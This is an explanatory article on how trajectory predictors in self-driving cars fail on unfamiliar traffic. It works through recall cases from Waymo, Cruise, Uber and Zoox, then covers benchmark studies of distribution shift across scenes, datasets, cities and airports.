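Waymo recalled 444 driving systems because the software may have "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". This could happen when the wheels on the towed vehicle's rearmost axle were turned well to one side, so that it stayed at an angle to the towing vehicle instead of following in its track. Waymo began installing new software nine days after the collisions and finished on January 12, 2024.

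Vehicles normally travel in the direction in which their bodies point, apart from small differences in turns. If a predictor relies on this, and a vehicle's body is at an angle α to its actual direction of travel, then the forecast is off to the side after h seconds by

v · h · sin α

where v is the speed. At 10 m/s and an angle of only 10 degrees, the error after 3 seconds is 5.2 m, more than the width of a lane. Such a forecast could show the pickup leaving the lane when it was going to stay there. This is an illustration, since Waymo did not publish the forecast itself. Constant velocity ignores which way a vehicle points, so it would probably have done well here, provided the tow truck kept a steady course.

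In the table's terms, this is a new combination of familiar values. Pickups, tow trucks and angled vehicles are all ordinary, but vehicles rarely move steadily in one direction while pointing in another. A gap in the training data is plausible, since Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare and its fleet had driven a little over 10 million miles without a driver by the time of the recall.

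An assumption built into the motion model would explain the collisions equally well. Towed vehicles usually follow the vehicle in front, and engineers might have designed the model to expect that. In that case, recordings of badly towed pickups would not have helped until someone changed the model. The repair took nine days, which is enough time either to alter a rule or to retrain a network on a few added examples, so its speed doesn't show which explanation is right. A failure to detect or track the pickup is the least likely explanation, because Waymo says the software was tracking it and predicted its motion wrongly, although an error in the pickup's estimated orientation could have contributed.

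Cars in a fleet run the same software, so if one mishandles a situation, the next probably will too, as happened in the repeat collision. Two human drivers would be less likely to make the same mistake within minutes of each other.

### A bus whose front section disappeared from view

On March 23, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus. The bus was articulated, meaning that it had two sections with a flexible joint between them. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) gives the sequence:

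1. The bus began to pull out of a stop ahead of the car, and the car's sensors detected both sections.
2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front section.
3. Within a few seconds, the bus slowed down close to the car.
4. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward, and that the rear section would follow it.
5. The car braked too late.

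The Cruise vehicle hit the bus at about 10 mph, causing minor damage and no injuries, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. Cruise updated its software two days later and recalled 300 driving systems.

A small error in the forecast can use up most of a short gap. Suppose a bus travelling at 5 m/s brakes at 2 m/s². After 2 seconds it has moved 6 m, but a constant-speed forecast puts it at 10 m. A car that plans around the forecast has 4 m less room than its software calculates.

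Missing training data is a poor explanation for this collision. Cruise's cars encountered buses like this every day, and the sensors could still detect the rear section slowing down. According to Cruise, the car reacted to the predicted movement of the front section instead of the actual movement of the rear. The design correctly assumed that the back of a bus follows the front. This assumption failed because the software could no longer detect the front section and prioritized its prediction of that section's movement over direct observation of the rear.

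The software's history supports this reading. Cruise traced the fault to a release of January 12, 2023, so a change in the software introduced it, rather than a change in the traffic. But a release can include a newly trained network, so the date alone does not rule out a problem with data.

Recordings of articulated buses that pulled out, hid their own front sections and braked within a few seconds would not have changed the forecast if the software always moved the rear section along with its estimate of the front. Cruise had plenty of experience with articulated buses, but perhaps none with this exact sequence, and its simulations indicated that a collision was very unlikely even under closely similar conditions. The lack of an exact match is not enough to blame the collision on a data gap, because any accident is unique when described in enough detail.

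### The Tempe crash and the discarded history

In the best-documented case, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's data to reconstruct what its software predicted at each moment.

The car was a modified Volvo travelling in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then assigned her a class and calculated her possible paths from a typical goal for that class and her previously detected positions (her tracking history). For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as stationary.

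Whenever the class changed, the software dropped the tracking history and started again. The main changes were as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
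| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The forecasts failed in two alternating ways. Immediately after the software changed the object's class, it had only one position for her, which is not enough to calculate a velocity, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the class lasted until the next reading, the software had some history again, but it combined this with the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would move along the lane. It never predicted that she would continue across the road.

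Both errors were substantial. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 5.5 m in 3.9 seconds, so a forecast that she would stand still was wrong by more than the width of a 4.1 m lane. A constant-velocity forecast from her full history would have shown her moving across the car's path.

A correct forecast 3.9 seconds before impact would have left enough time to stop. The car was then about 74 m from the point of impact, and it needed about 42 m to stop within the software's braking limits (7 m/s², building up by 5 m/s² each second). When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 m remained.

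Her death had other causes besides the wrong forecast. Uber had designed the software to hold back emergency braking for one second after detecting a hazard, and not to brake hard at all if hard braking could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking. The safety driver was looking down at a phone streaming a television show, and NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react.

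Uber's test vehicles had probably recorded people crossing away from a crosswalk, so a lack of such recordings does not easily explain the collision. A one-day count on that stretch of road found 66 pedestrians, compared with average northbound traffic of 16,800 vehicles a day. But the test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the safety drivers told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers "routinely" according to one part of the NTSB report, and "occasionally" according to another. The drivers' training included practice with motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

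Uber's engineers had not given pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere except near a crosswalk. The software could extrapolate a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity, but only while it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. It also discarded the history of her movement each time it changed her classification, so more recordings of jaywalkers would not have helped. The best explanation for the forecast is therefore these two design decisions, the missing goal and the discarded history, combined with unstable perception.

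A data gap may still have affected the classification. A person pushing a bicycle across a dark road looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, and a classifier trained on few such examples might well alternate between the two labels. The NTSB report doesn't cover the classifier's training data, so this is only a possibility.

Uber's later changes fit the design explanation. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. When Uber replayed the sensor data through a version from September 2018, the software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that this version also contained other changes. The replay therefore can't show how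 much of the improvement came from keeping the earlier positions.

### Other recalls that involve a wrong forecast

At least four recent recalls of self-driving cars involve wrong forecasts of other road users' behaviour. Some others are unrelated to prediction. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) concerns a fault in the car's own lane changes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which followed a restriction on freeway driving, concerns construction zones that the software failed to recognise or gave too little priority.

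In June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn, crossing oncoming traffic with no signal to hold that traffic back. A car was approaching at about 40 mph, in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) confirms that the software predicted this car would turn right into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped in the junction. The other driver then left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. Cruise suspended such turns, reduced its operating area and updated the software in July. The recall covered 80 systems, and the company counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns.

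If the lane is the main input, this is a case of the same inputs followed by different behaviour, because cars in a right-turn lane normally turn right. The speed makes it look more like a new combination of inputs. On a bend with a radius of 15 m, a car at 40 mph would need a sideways acceleration of v²/r = 21 m/s², about twice what tyres can provide on a dry road. The driver would have had to slow to about 27 mph or less to make the turn. A predictor that gave speed enough weight could have given the turn a lower probability, whether it learned the effect of speed from recordings or calculated it with a formula.

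The Cruise car may also have affected the other driver by stopping in the junction. The driver changed course after the car had stopped, possibly to avoid it. The filing gives no reason for the swerve, so we can't tell which kind of mismatch this was.

In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), when a car edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane, and plan the robotaxi's path accordingly. Zoox paused its driverless fleet, found in simulation that the problem arose only above 40 mph, and resumed service on slower routes while it tested a fix. It recalled 270 vehicles, and all of them had new software by April 17.

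The 40 mph threshold may reflect the edge of a training range or the longer braking distance at higher speeds. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², a vehicle needs 32 m to stop from 40 mph and 18 m from 30 mph. A slower robotaxi could make the same wrong forecast and still have room to correct it. The filing links the higher speed to both the overconfident forecast and the inability to avoid a collision, so it supports either explanation.

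A predictor can be overconfident even without a gap in its training data. Drivers edging out of driveways sometimes go and sometimes wait, and a predictor could be trained on thousands of examples of both and still assign the probabilities badly.

**Zoox, April 2024.** Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025). In one of the incidents behind the recall, a motorcycle passing between lanes in San Francisco came up quickly behind a Zoox test vehicle. Zoox wrote in its chronology that the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard", and the motorcycle ran into the back of the vehicle. Four days earlier, another motorcycle had hit a Zoox vehicle that braked too hard for a cyclist alongside it. In its investigation, NHTSA linked Zoox vehicles to four collisions, three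 of them with injuries.

Of these cases, the San Francisco collision comes closest to a shift caused by the system's own actions. People riding behind a car rarely see it brake hard for no visible reason, so recordings of ordinary traffic would contain few examples of how they respond. That shortage can explain why the braking ended in a collision, but not the false alarm that came before the braking.

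In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an August 20 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. An existing feature was meant to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new forecasts, the software sometimes classified a stopped car as an obstruction that should move. The company recalled 3,067 systems and reported 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

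The predictor had changed, although the school buses had not. Its forecasts were the input to another part of the software, which had not shown this behaviour with the old predictor's forecasts. A developer can therefore create a distribution shift inside its own system by replacing one component, even if the new component is more accurate on average. In November 2025, Waymo finished installing an update that stopped the software from giving priority to moving out of the way. The update may not have solved the whole problem, because in November 2026 NHTSA was investigating reports that the cars were still passing stopped school buses, according to Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*.

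## How much accuracy is lost on unfamiliar roads and traffic

Recall filings describe individual failures, but they don't show how much accuracy predictors typically lose in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers can measure that loss by training a predictor on some kinds of recorded scene and testing it on another kind. Standard benchmarks don't measure it, because their test scenes share sensors, map format, geography and selection process with the training scenes (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025, *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*).

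### Withholding one kind of scene

ControlledShifts (Navarro et al., August 2026) uses a single dataset and changes only which scenes go into training. For each of three properties, it splits about 45,000 Waymo scenes into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The validation scenes resemble the training scenes, but the test scenes come from one extreme of the property, so the networks have not trained on anything similar.

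**Irrelevant agents.** Human annotators had marked the agents that influence the recording vehicle. The researchers withheld the scenes with the most unmarked agents, then deleted the unmarked agents from the test scenes. Ideally, deleting them would not change the forecast for the vehicle.

The researchers scored each scene's safety relevance by how critical the surrounding traffic was to the recording vehicle. They withheld the highest-scoring 15%, which includes scenes where several agents cross the vehicle's intended path.

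To test unfamiliar road layouts, the researchers converted each map into a graph, grouped graphs with similar structure, and held out the groups that differed most clearly from the rest.

They also split the scenes at random, as a control, and trained five networks on each split. The smallest, a baseline with 624,000 parameters, receives only the vehicle's own track. The other four also use the map and the surrounding traffic, and range from AutoBot, with 1.5 million parameters, to a reduced version of MTR with 27 million. The table shows how much the final error of the best of six forecasts changes between the validation scenes and the test scenes.

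| Network | Random split | Irrelevant agents | Safety relevance | Road layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track-only baseline | +1.2% | +12.3% | +3.0% | −4.6% |
| AutoBot | −0.7% | +27.4% | +21.2% | +36.6% |
| SceneTransformer | +1.3% | +23.2% | +8.1% | +17.5% |
| Wayformer | +0.9% | +21.3% | +11.5% | +8.0% |
| MTR | +0.2% | +21.3% | +10.6% | +7.6% |
| Mean of all five | +0.6% | +21.1% | +10.9% | +13.0% |
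| Mean without the baseline | +0.4% | +23.3% | +12.9% | +17.4% |

The published means include the baseline, which makes the typical loss look smaller than it is for the networks that developers would actually use.

Some of the increase in error may be due to the withheld scenes being harder to predict rather than unfamiliar. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to test a second network trained on scenes of the withheld kind. The baseline never receives other agents as input, so deleting them can't affect its forecasts, yet its error rose by 12.3% on those test scenes. The vehicles' own motion must therefore have been harder to predict there, which probably explains part of the larger networks' increase in error too.

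In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) tested a strong predictor on new combinations of familiar conditions instead of one extreme. They classified each scene by the recording vehicle's situation and the behaviour of the surrounding traffic, then withheld some pairings from training. The predictor performed 5.0% worse in one version of the test and 14.7% worse in another.

### Simpler roads, larger errors

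The withheld road layouts are simpler than the ones used for training, which include dense junctions and parking areas. They are mostly long parallel corridors with few crossings, where vehicles go straight. The baseline's final error fell from 8.0 m to 7.7 m on these roads, but all four larger networks got worse. Wayformer's error rose from 2.7 m to 2.9 m and SceneTransformer's from 3.9 m to 4.6 m.

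The unfamiliar layout is a more likely cause of these losses than greater difficulty, since the network without a map did slightly better on these scenes by this measure, though its miss rate rose from 68% to 72%. A developer therefore can't assume that a predictor trained in a complicated city will do at least as well on a simple road. The larger networks were still far more accurate than the baseline after the shift, so the result isn't a reason to discard the map.

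AutoBot's figures need some caution. On the withheld safety scenes, its average error over the whole forecast was 3.6 m, higher than its final error of 3.3 m, although errors normally grow with time. When Feng and colleagues tested AutoBot on Waymo scenes, its average error was 0.73 m and its final error was 1.65 m. The ControlledShifts version of AutoBot may have had a fault in the middle part of its forecasts. Without AutoBot and the baseline, the mean rise on new layouts is 11%.

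### Better accuracy, more predicted collisions

The safety shift had the smallest effect on mean final error but the largest on collisions. The collision rate, counted at a distance of 0.25 m, rose from 4.9% to 6.0% on average, an increase of about 26%. The baseline's rate rose by 8%, and the average increase without the baseline was 30%. Traffic is tighter in these scenes, so even an equally accurate forecast would come close to other agents more often.

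Three of the four larger networks had higher collision rates than the baseline in every test, including the random split. The collision rates on the withheld safety scenes were as follows.

| Network | Final error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Track-only baseline | 11.3 m | 5.3% |
| AutoBot | 3.3 m | 3.2% |
| SceneTransformer | 4.1 m | 7.8% |
| Wayformer | 2.4 m | 6.6% |
| MTR | 3.5 m | 7.0% |

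Navarro and colleagues conclude that the larger networks have learned the shape of the likely path without becoming correspondingly safer. The collision rate may also favour the baseline, because a forecast that ends 11 m from the vehicle's true position may lie off the road, where there is nothing to hit, while a more accurate one lies in a lane with other traffic. A low collision rate is therefore reassuring only if the displacement error is also low.

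### Quality and stability

Navarro and colleagues summarise each network's results in two scores. Both start from a ratio of errors:

ρ = error of a reference / error of the network

They calculate this ratio for the familiar scenes and for the withheld scenes, then combine the two with a geometric mean:

score = average over five error measures of √(ρ_familiar · ρ_withheld)

The **quality** score compares the network's errors with those of the track-only baseline on the same scenes. A score of 2 means the network's errors are roughly half as large. The **stability** score compares the network's errors in the shifted experiment with those of the same type of network trained and tested on the random split. A score below 1 means the errors were larger in the shifted experiment.

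Take Wayformer's final error in the road layout experiment. The calculation for this one measure is

quality: √(8.042/2.717 × 7.676/2.934) = 2.78

stability: √(2.306/2.717 × 2.327/2.934) = 0.82

The baseline has a quality of 1 by definition, and its stability for final error is √(10.561/8.042 × 10.692/7.676) = 1.35. Across all five measures, its stability on new layouts is 1.19, the best of any network, even though its final error there is 7.7 m.

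| Network | Quality, mean of three shifts | Stability, mean of three shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Track-only baseline | 1.00 | 1.03 |

A weak model can look robust because it has little accuracy to lose. The baseline gains nothing from the map, so an unusual map can't make it worse. Someone who chose a predictor by stability alone would choose the baseline and accept errors two to three times as large. Error on unfamiliar scenes is a better basis for the choice. Stability mainly indicates how far a score from familiar scenes can be trusted on unfamiliar ones.

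Another weakness of the stability score is that it can exceed 1 even when a network loses accuracy under the shift. Wayformer scored 1.03 on the safety shift, although its final error was 11.5% higher on withheld scenes than on familiar ones. Withholding the most critical scenes had left easier ones for validation, and Wayformer's good result on those offset the loss.

The other weakness is that Navarro and colleagues trained each network only once per split, so some of the measured differences may be due to chance. The random split and the layout split divide the same 45,000 scenes, so a given type of network should have about the same overall error in both experiments. However, the baseline's final error was about 10.6 m in one and 8.0 m in the other. This difference of about a quarter suggests that separate training runs can differ by more than many of the measured shifts. This affects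 the percentages in the first table less, because each compares results from the same trained network.

### From one dataset to another

Accuracy usually drops more when the whole dataset changes. For UniTraj, Feng and colleagues converted three driving datasets to a common format, trained networks on each and tested them on all three. The networks used two seconds of history to forecast the next six seconds. The table gives MTR's error in metres at the end of the best of its six forecasts, plus a penalty of up to 1 for giving that forecast a low probability.

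| Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (32,000 tracks) | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 (180,000 tracks) | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo (1.8 million tracks) | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |

Scores are best compared within a column, between a network trained on another dataset and one trained on the test dataset. On Waymo scenes, the network trained on Argoverse 2 scored 4.68, more than twice the 2.13 of the network trained on Waymo. The Waymo network scored 75% worse than the Argoverse 2 network on Argoverse 2 scenes, but only 8% worse than the nuScenes network on nuScenes scenes. For pedestrians, AutoBot's scores were 25% and 14% worse when it was transferred between Argoverse 2 and Waymo.

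For all three types of network that Feng and colleagues tested, those trained on Waymo transferred best, followed by Argoverse 2 and then nuScenes. Waymo is by far the largest dataset, so they repeated the test with AutoBot, using 30,000 tracks from each. The order did not change, with average scores of 3.89, 4.21 and 4.91 (lower is better). They attribute Waymo's remaining advantage to variety. It has about twice the share of turns, and only 24% of its tracks fall in the easiest class, compared with more than 40% in the other two. Size still helped, as AutoBot's score on nuScenes improved from 4.42 with 30,000 Waymo tracks to 3.73 with all of them.

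The accuracy lost between two datasets depends on which one is used for training, because one dataset can contain most of what is in another without the reverse being true. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap for 24 datasets in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*. They trained a network to summarise any scene in 32 numbers and described each dataset by the distribution of its summaries. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another and is large when the test dataset contains many scenes that are rare in the training dataset. The divergence was 358 for training on Waymo and testing on nuScenes, and 36,602 for the reverse.

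Across all 552 pairs of datasets, the divergence had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the error of a separate predictor trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The ratio of average speeds alone had a correlation of 0.62. Comparing average speeds is therefore a useful first check, but it misses much of what makes traffic unfamiliar. A rank correlation helps to order the candidates but doesn't give the error in metres.

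### Changing only the place

Datasets differ in their sensors and annotation processes as well as their roads. To reduce the effect of sensors and annotation, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 10,000 samples from each of three cities in a single dataset, nuPlan, and scored it the same way.

| Trained on | Tested on Pittsburgh | Tested on Boston | Tested on Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
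| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Networks trained in another city did between 23% and 104% worse than the local network. The network trained in Singapore had the worst average, probably because traffic there drives on the left. But the Boston network scored 4.1 in Pittsburgh, 71% worse than the local network, even though traffic drives on the right in both cities.

Demmler, Häringer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Features*, compared networks trained on recordings from Bosch test vehicles in Stuttgart, Germany, and Sunnyvale, California, and found a loss of accuracy in only one direction. In Sunnyvale, the network trained on Stuttgart data had a final error of 0.71 m, the same as the network trained locally. In Stuttgart, the Sunnyvale network had an error of 1.78 m, compared with 0.71 m for the local one. The Stuttgart dataset was larger and better balanced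 between urban and rural driving, while the Sunnyvale dataset contained more highway driving. The range of driving in the training data evidently mattered more than the change of country.

That range also seems to matter in the researchers' comparison with Argoverse 2, which covers city driving at up to about 70 km/h. On their own recordings, which reach 150 km/h, a network trained on Argoverse 2 had a final error of 1.37 m, about twice that of a network trained on the Bosch data. At one roundabout, a layout that is rare in Argoverse 2, the Argoverse-trained network's forecasts did not reliably stay on the road.

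*HetroD* (2026) uses drone recordings from six sites in Taiwan to test the effects of new places and new times separately. MTR's error was 0.44 m when its training and test scenes came from the same sites and 1.17 m when the test sites were new, an increase of 166%. Wayformer's error rose by 104%, from 0.75 m to 1.53 m. Training on the morning rush and testing on the quieter late morning changed MTR's error by only −5% and Wayformer's by +1%. The large percentages for new sites partly reflect the low starting errors, since both models' errors grew by less than a metre. The time test went from busy traffic to quiet traffic, which is the easier direction.

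### From intersections to roundabouts

Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) reported much smaller losses in *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction*. They designed a network to cope with unfamiliar scenes, trained it only on intersections, and tested it on roundabouts, using the INTERACTION dataset, which labels each type of road. The network's error at the end of a three-second prediction rose by about 10%, from 1.41 m at intersections to 1.56 m at roundabouts.

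The intersection network's result on roundabouts seems to be good evidence that a predictor can handle a new layout, but the size of the loss depends on which network it is compared with. Its error was 44% higher than the 1.08 m of a network of the same design trained on roundabouts, and about twice the 0.76 m of a network trained on the full dataset.

The intersection network was also weak at intersections, where its error of 1.41 m was nearly twice the 0.73 m of the network trained on everything and slightly worse than the roundabout network's 1.39 m. As with the track-only baseline, the network looks robust partly because it did poorly on the type of road it was trained on. The training sets may have been too small or too narrow.

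Two years earlier, the same four researchers had tested a standard network, VectorNet, on INTERACTION in *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation* (2022). Some of the trained networks stayed accurate in similar scenes but failed in new ones, and the researchers concluded that accuracy suffered severely on unfamiliar data. Even at the locations where the networks were trained, miss rates ranged from 6% at a Chinese merging site to 46% at a German roundabout. The researchers named the roundabout's much smaller training set as a likely cause of its high miss rate. The small losses found in 2024 may therefore depend on the newer design, and they don't show that networks trained on intersections generally predict well at roundabouts.

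### What else changes between datasets

A drone has an almost unobstructed view of every road user, whereas a car's sensors often lose sight of one road user behind another, which leaves gaps in the tracks. In *HetroD*, MTR scored 26.5 on Waymo scenes after training on the Taiwanese drone data, compared with 2.3 after training on Waymo. Training on drone data from China gave almost the same score, 26.3. The researchers think the viewpoint explains much of the gap. However, the traffic also differs, as scooters outnumber cars at the Taiwanese sites, so the scores don't show how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar behaviour.

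Software usually produces the recorded tracks from sensor readings and may smooth them. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compares Waymo's dataset with independent recordings of robotaxi traffic in Phoenix and finds that Waymo's has too few short gaps between vehicles and too few sharp decelerations. Smoothing is one possible reason, but the two collections also differ in place, period and sensors. A network trained on a dataset that lacks hard braking may not learn to predict it, and a test on the same dataset would not reveal the problem.

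**Scene selection.** Dataset builders search their recordings for interesting moments, such as a vehicle about to turn or brake. Yao and colleagues found that this can distort comparisons between datasets. They converted Argoverse 2 and Waymo to a common format with five seconds of history and expected networks trained on Waymo, the larger set, to transfer better. But their own network's average error for its most probable forecast rose by 78% when it was trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, and hardly changed in the other direction. Feng and colleagues found the opposite order with two seconds of history.

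One possible explanation is the longer history. Waymo normally provides about one second of history. With five seconds, part of a turn or braking manoeuvre has already happened when the forecast begins, so the network trains on an easier task. Yao and colleagues support this by showing that Waymo vehicles keep closer to constant velocity after the five-second mark. They also suggest that Waymo's tracks contain less measurement noise, so a network trained on them would be unprepared for the noisier Argoverse 2. They did not test the two explanations separately. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* shows that the two datasets also differ in road geometry.

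Researchers who use the same multi-location drone dataset may split its scenes at random, take a share of the recordings from every location, or hold out whole locations, according to *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025). With the first two methods, a network can be tested on the same roads it trained on. MTR's much larger error at new Taiwanese sites suggests that the choice of split can greatly affect measured accuracy.

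## What happens when a predictor is moved to a new site

Airports are useful for measuring how much accuracy a predictor loses at a new site because each has a boundary, a fixed map and its own traffic. The US Federal Aviation Administration also streams position reports from many airports through a single programme, so comparisons between airports avoid some of the recording differences that complicate comparisons between driving datasets.

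### The Amelia data

The Amelia dataset contains more than two years of these reports, from 42 US airports. Its researchers trained and tested their network on one month of data from each of ten airports: Anchorage, Boston, Chicago Midway, Los Angeles, New Orleans, New York JFK, Newark, San Francisco, Seattle and Washington Reagan. They kept a random 20% of the days for testing.

The network uses 10 seconds of history to forecast the next 50 seconds. In that time, an aircraft taking off can travel several kilometres, while one waiting at a hold line may not move at all. The network makes four forecasts, and the errors below are for the one closest to the actual trajectory.

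The ten airports differ widely. New Orleans has two runways and a map of 1,408 points, while Los Angeles has four parallel runways and 10,728 points. The month of data contains about 10 million positions at New Orleans and 53 million at JFK. The month also varies by airport (May for Los Angeles, July for New Orleans, November for Anchorage), so a difference between airports may be partly seasonal. Software filled in about 10% of the positions at JFK and Washington, but only 0.1% at New Orleans.

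### From ten training airports to one

The researchers first trained a separate network for each airport. They then trained shared networks on progressively fewer airports and tested each one on all ten. They removed Los Angeles, New Orleans and JFK first, then Seattle, Washington and Anchorage together, then San Francisco, Boston and Newark one at a time, which left only Midway for the last network. The table shows the average error in metres over the 50 seconds.

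| Training data | Mean of all ten airports | Mean of Los Angeles, New Orleans and JFK |
|---|---|---|
| Each airport's own | 22.18 | 21.03 |
| Ten airports | 23.27 | 19.68 |
| Seven airports | 23.38 | 24.06 |
| Four airports | 24.58 | 24.31 |
| Three airports | 26.59 | 25.97 |
| Two airports | 29.94 | 29.58 |
| Midway only | 42.44 | 41.10 |

The network trained only at Midway had an average error of 42.44 m, compared with 22.18 m for the networks trained at each airport. This is a rise of 91%:

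(42.44 − 22.18) / 22.18 = 0.91

The published table gives 47.73% for the same comparison because the researchers divided the difference by the larger error, 42.44 m. Midway is one of the ten test airports, and its error is the same in both cases. Over the nine unfamiliar airports, the average error rose by 96%, from 23.37 m to 45.88 m.

Longer forecasts lost more. Over 20 seconds, the average for all ten airports rose by 65%, from 6.38 m to 10.52 m.

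As the training set grows, the ten-airport average improves partly because more of the test airports are in it. The last column avoids this by covering only Los Angeles, New Orleans and JFK, which were absent from the training data of every shared network except the one trained on ten airports. Adding Newark to the Midway training data reduced the mean error at these three airports from 41.10 m to 29.58 m. Going from four training airports to seven reduced it by only 0.25 m, and adding recordings from the three airports then reduced it by another 4.38 m. Each additional airport brought another month of data as well as a new layout, so these results don't separate the effect of more varied layouts from the effect of more data.

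### Three airports the network had never seen

The seven-airport network performed very differently at the three airports missing from its training.

| | New Orleans | JFK | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in the map | 1,408 | 7,090 | 10,728 |
| Recorded positions | 10 million | 53 million | 43 million |
| Error of the local network | 9.89 m | 17.11 m | 36.08 m |
| Error of the seven-airport network | 19.87 m | 17.71 m | 34.60 m |
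| Change from the local network | +101% | +4% | −4% |
| Error of the ten-airport network | 12.31 m | 17.00 m | 29.73 m |

The order is the opposite of what the difficulty of the sites would suggest. New Orleans has the simplest map, the least traffic and the lowest local error of the three, yet its error doubled. Its error also rose the most in metres, so the large percentage increase is not just a result of the small starting error.

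A site's difficulty was a better guide to the size of the error after the move, which was still largest at Los Angeles. But an operator deciding whether to collect local recordings needs to know how much they would improve accuracy, and the improvement may be largest at an easy site.

Local data could still be useful at Los Angeles, even though the seven-airport network had a lower error there than the local network. The ten-airport network, which had trained on Los Angeles, reached an error of 29.73 m, and the seven-airport network's error was 16% higher. A comparison with the local network misses this gap because that network is a weak reference at this airport. Compared with the ten-airport network, the seven-airport network was 4% worse at JFK and 61% worse at New Orleans.

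The ten-airport result also helps separate two causes of the higher error at New Orleans. Training one network on New Orleans and nine other airports raised the error there from 9.89 m to 12.31 m. Removing New Orleans, Los Angeles and JFK from the training data raised it further, to 19.87 m. This removal accounts for about three quarters of the total increase, probably mostly because the network had no New Orleans recordings.

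### Possible reasons for the loss at New Orleans

These experiments don't isolate a cause, so any explanation is conjecture. One factor may be that the New Orleans map has far fewer points than the training maps. The maps of the seven training airports have between 4,132 and 9,032 points. JFK's map is within that range and Los Angeles's has 19% more points than the largest training map, but New Orleans's has only a third as many as the smallest. With fewer taxiways nearby, the hundred map points nearest to an aircraft probably extend farther from it and form a pattern unlike those in the training data.

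The same reasoning fails for traffic volume. JFK has 53 million positions, well above the training airports' maximum of 38 million, yet the error there barely changed. With only three airports to explain, it is easy to find some quantity that ranks them in the right order.

Runway layout is another possible explanation, but the results at New Orleans don't support it. The Amelia researchers classify New Orleans and Washington as the only two of the ten airports with purely intersecting runways, so training on Washington might be expected to help at New Orleans. But the seven-airport network, which trained on Washington, had a larger error at New Orleans than the four-airport network, which did not train on Washington and had an error of 17.93 m.

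A third possibility is that a local network can learn a small airport's usual routes. If most aircraft at New Orleans follow a few routes, a network trained there can forecast them accurately without learning much that applies elsewhere. A low local error would then partly reflect knowledge of the site that a network trained at other airports lacks. The results at Midway are consistent with this, since the error there rose from 11.50 m with a local network to 15.30 m with a network trained on all ten airports.

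A measure of how well the training data match a new site may be more useful than a measure of the site's difficulty. Westny and colleagues calculated one such measure, the divergence between road and pedestrian datasets. By this measure, recordings of congested Chinese traffic resemble those from two US freeways, I-80 and US-101, so geographic distance is a poor substitute for it. When the researchers excluded three datasets from the training of the network that produces the measure, the network still placed them near plausible neighbours. This suggests that the measure can be applied to a new site once some recordings from it exist.

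Its strong correlation with prediction error is less informative about transfer losses, because the errors were in metres and were not compared with those of a locally trained network. Part of the correlation may therefore come from fast traffic, which is hard to predict accurately with any training data.

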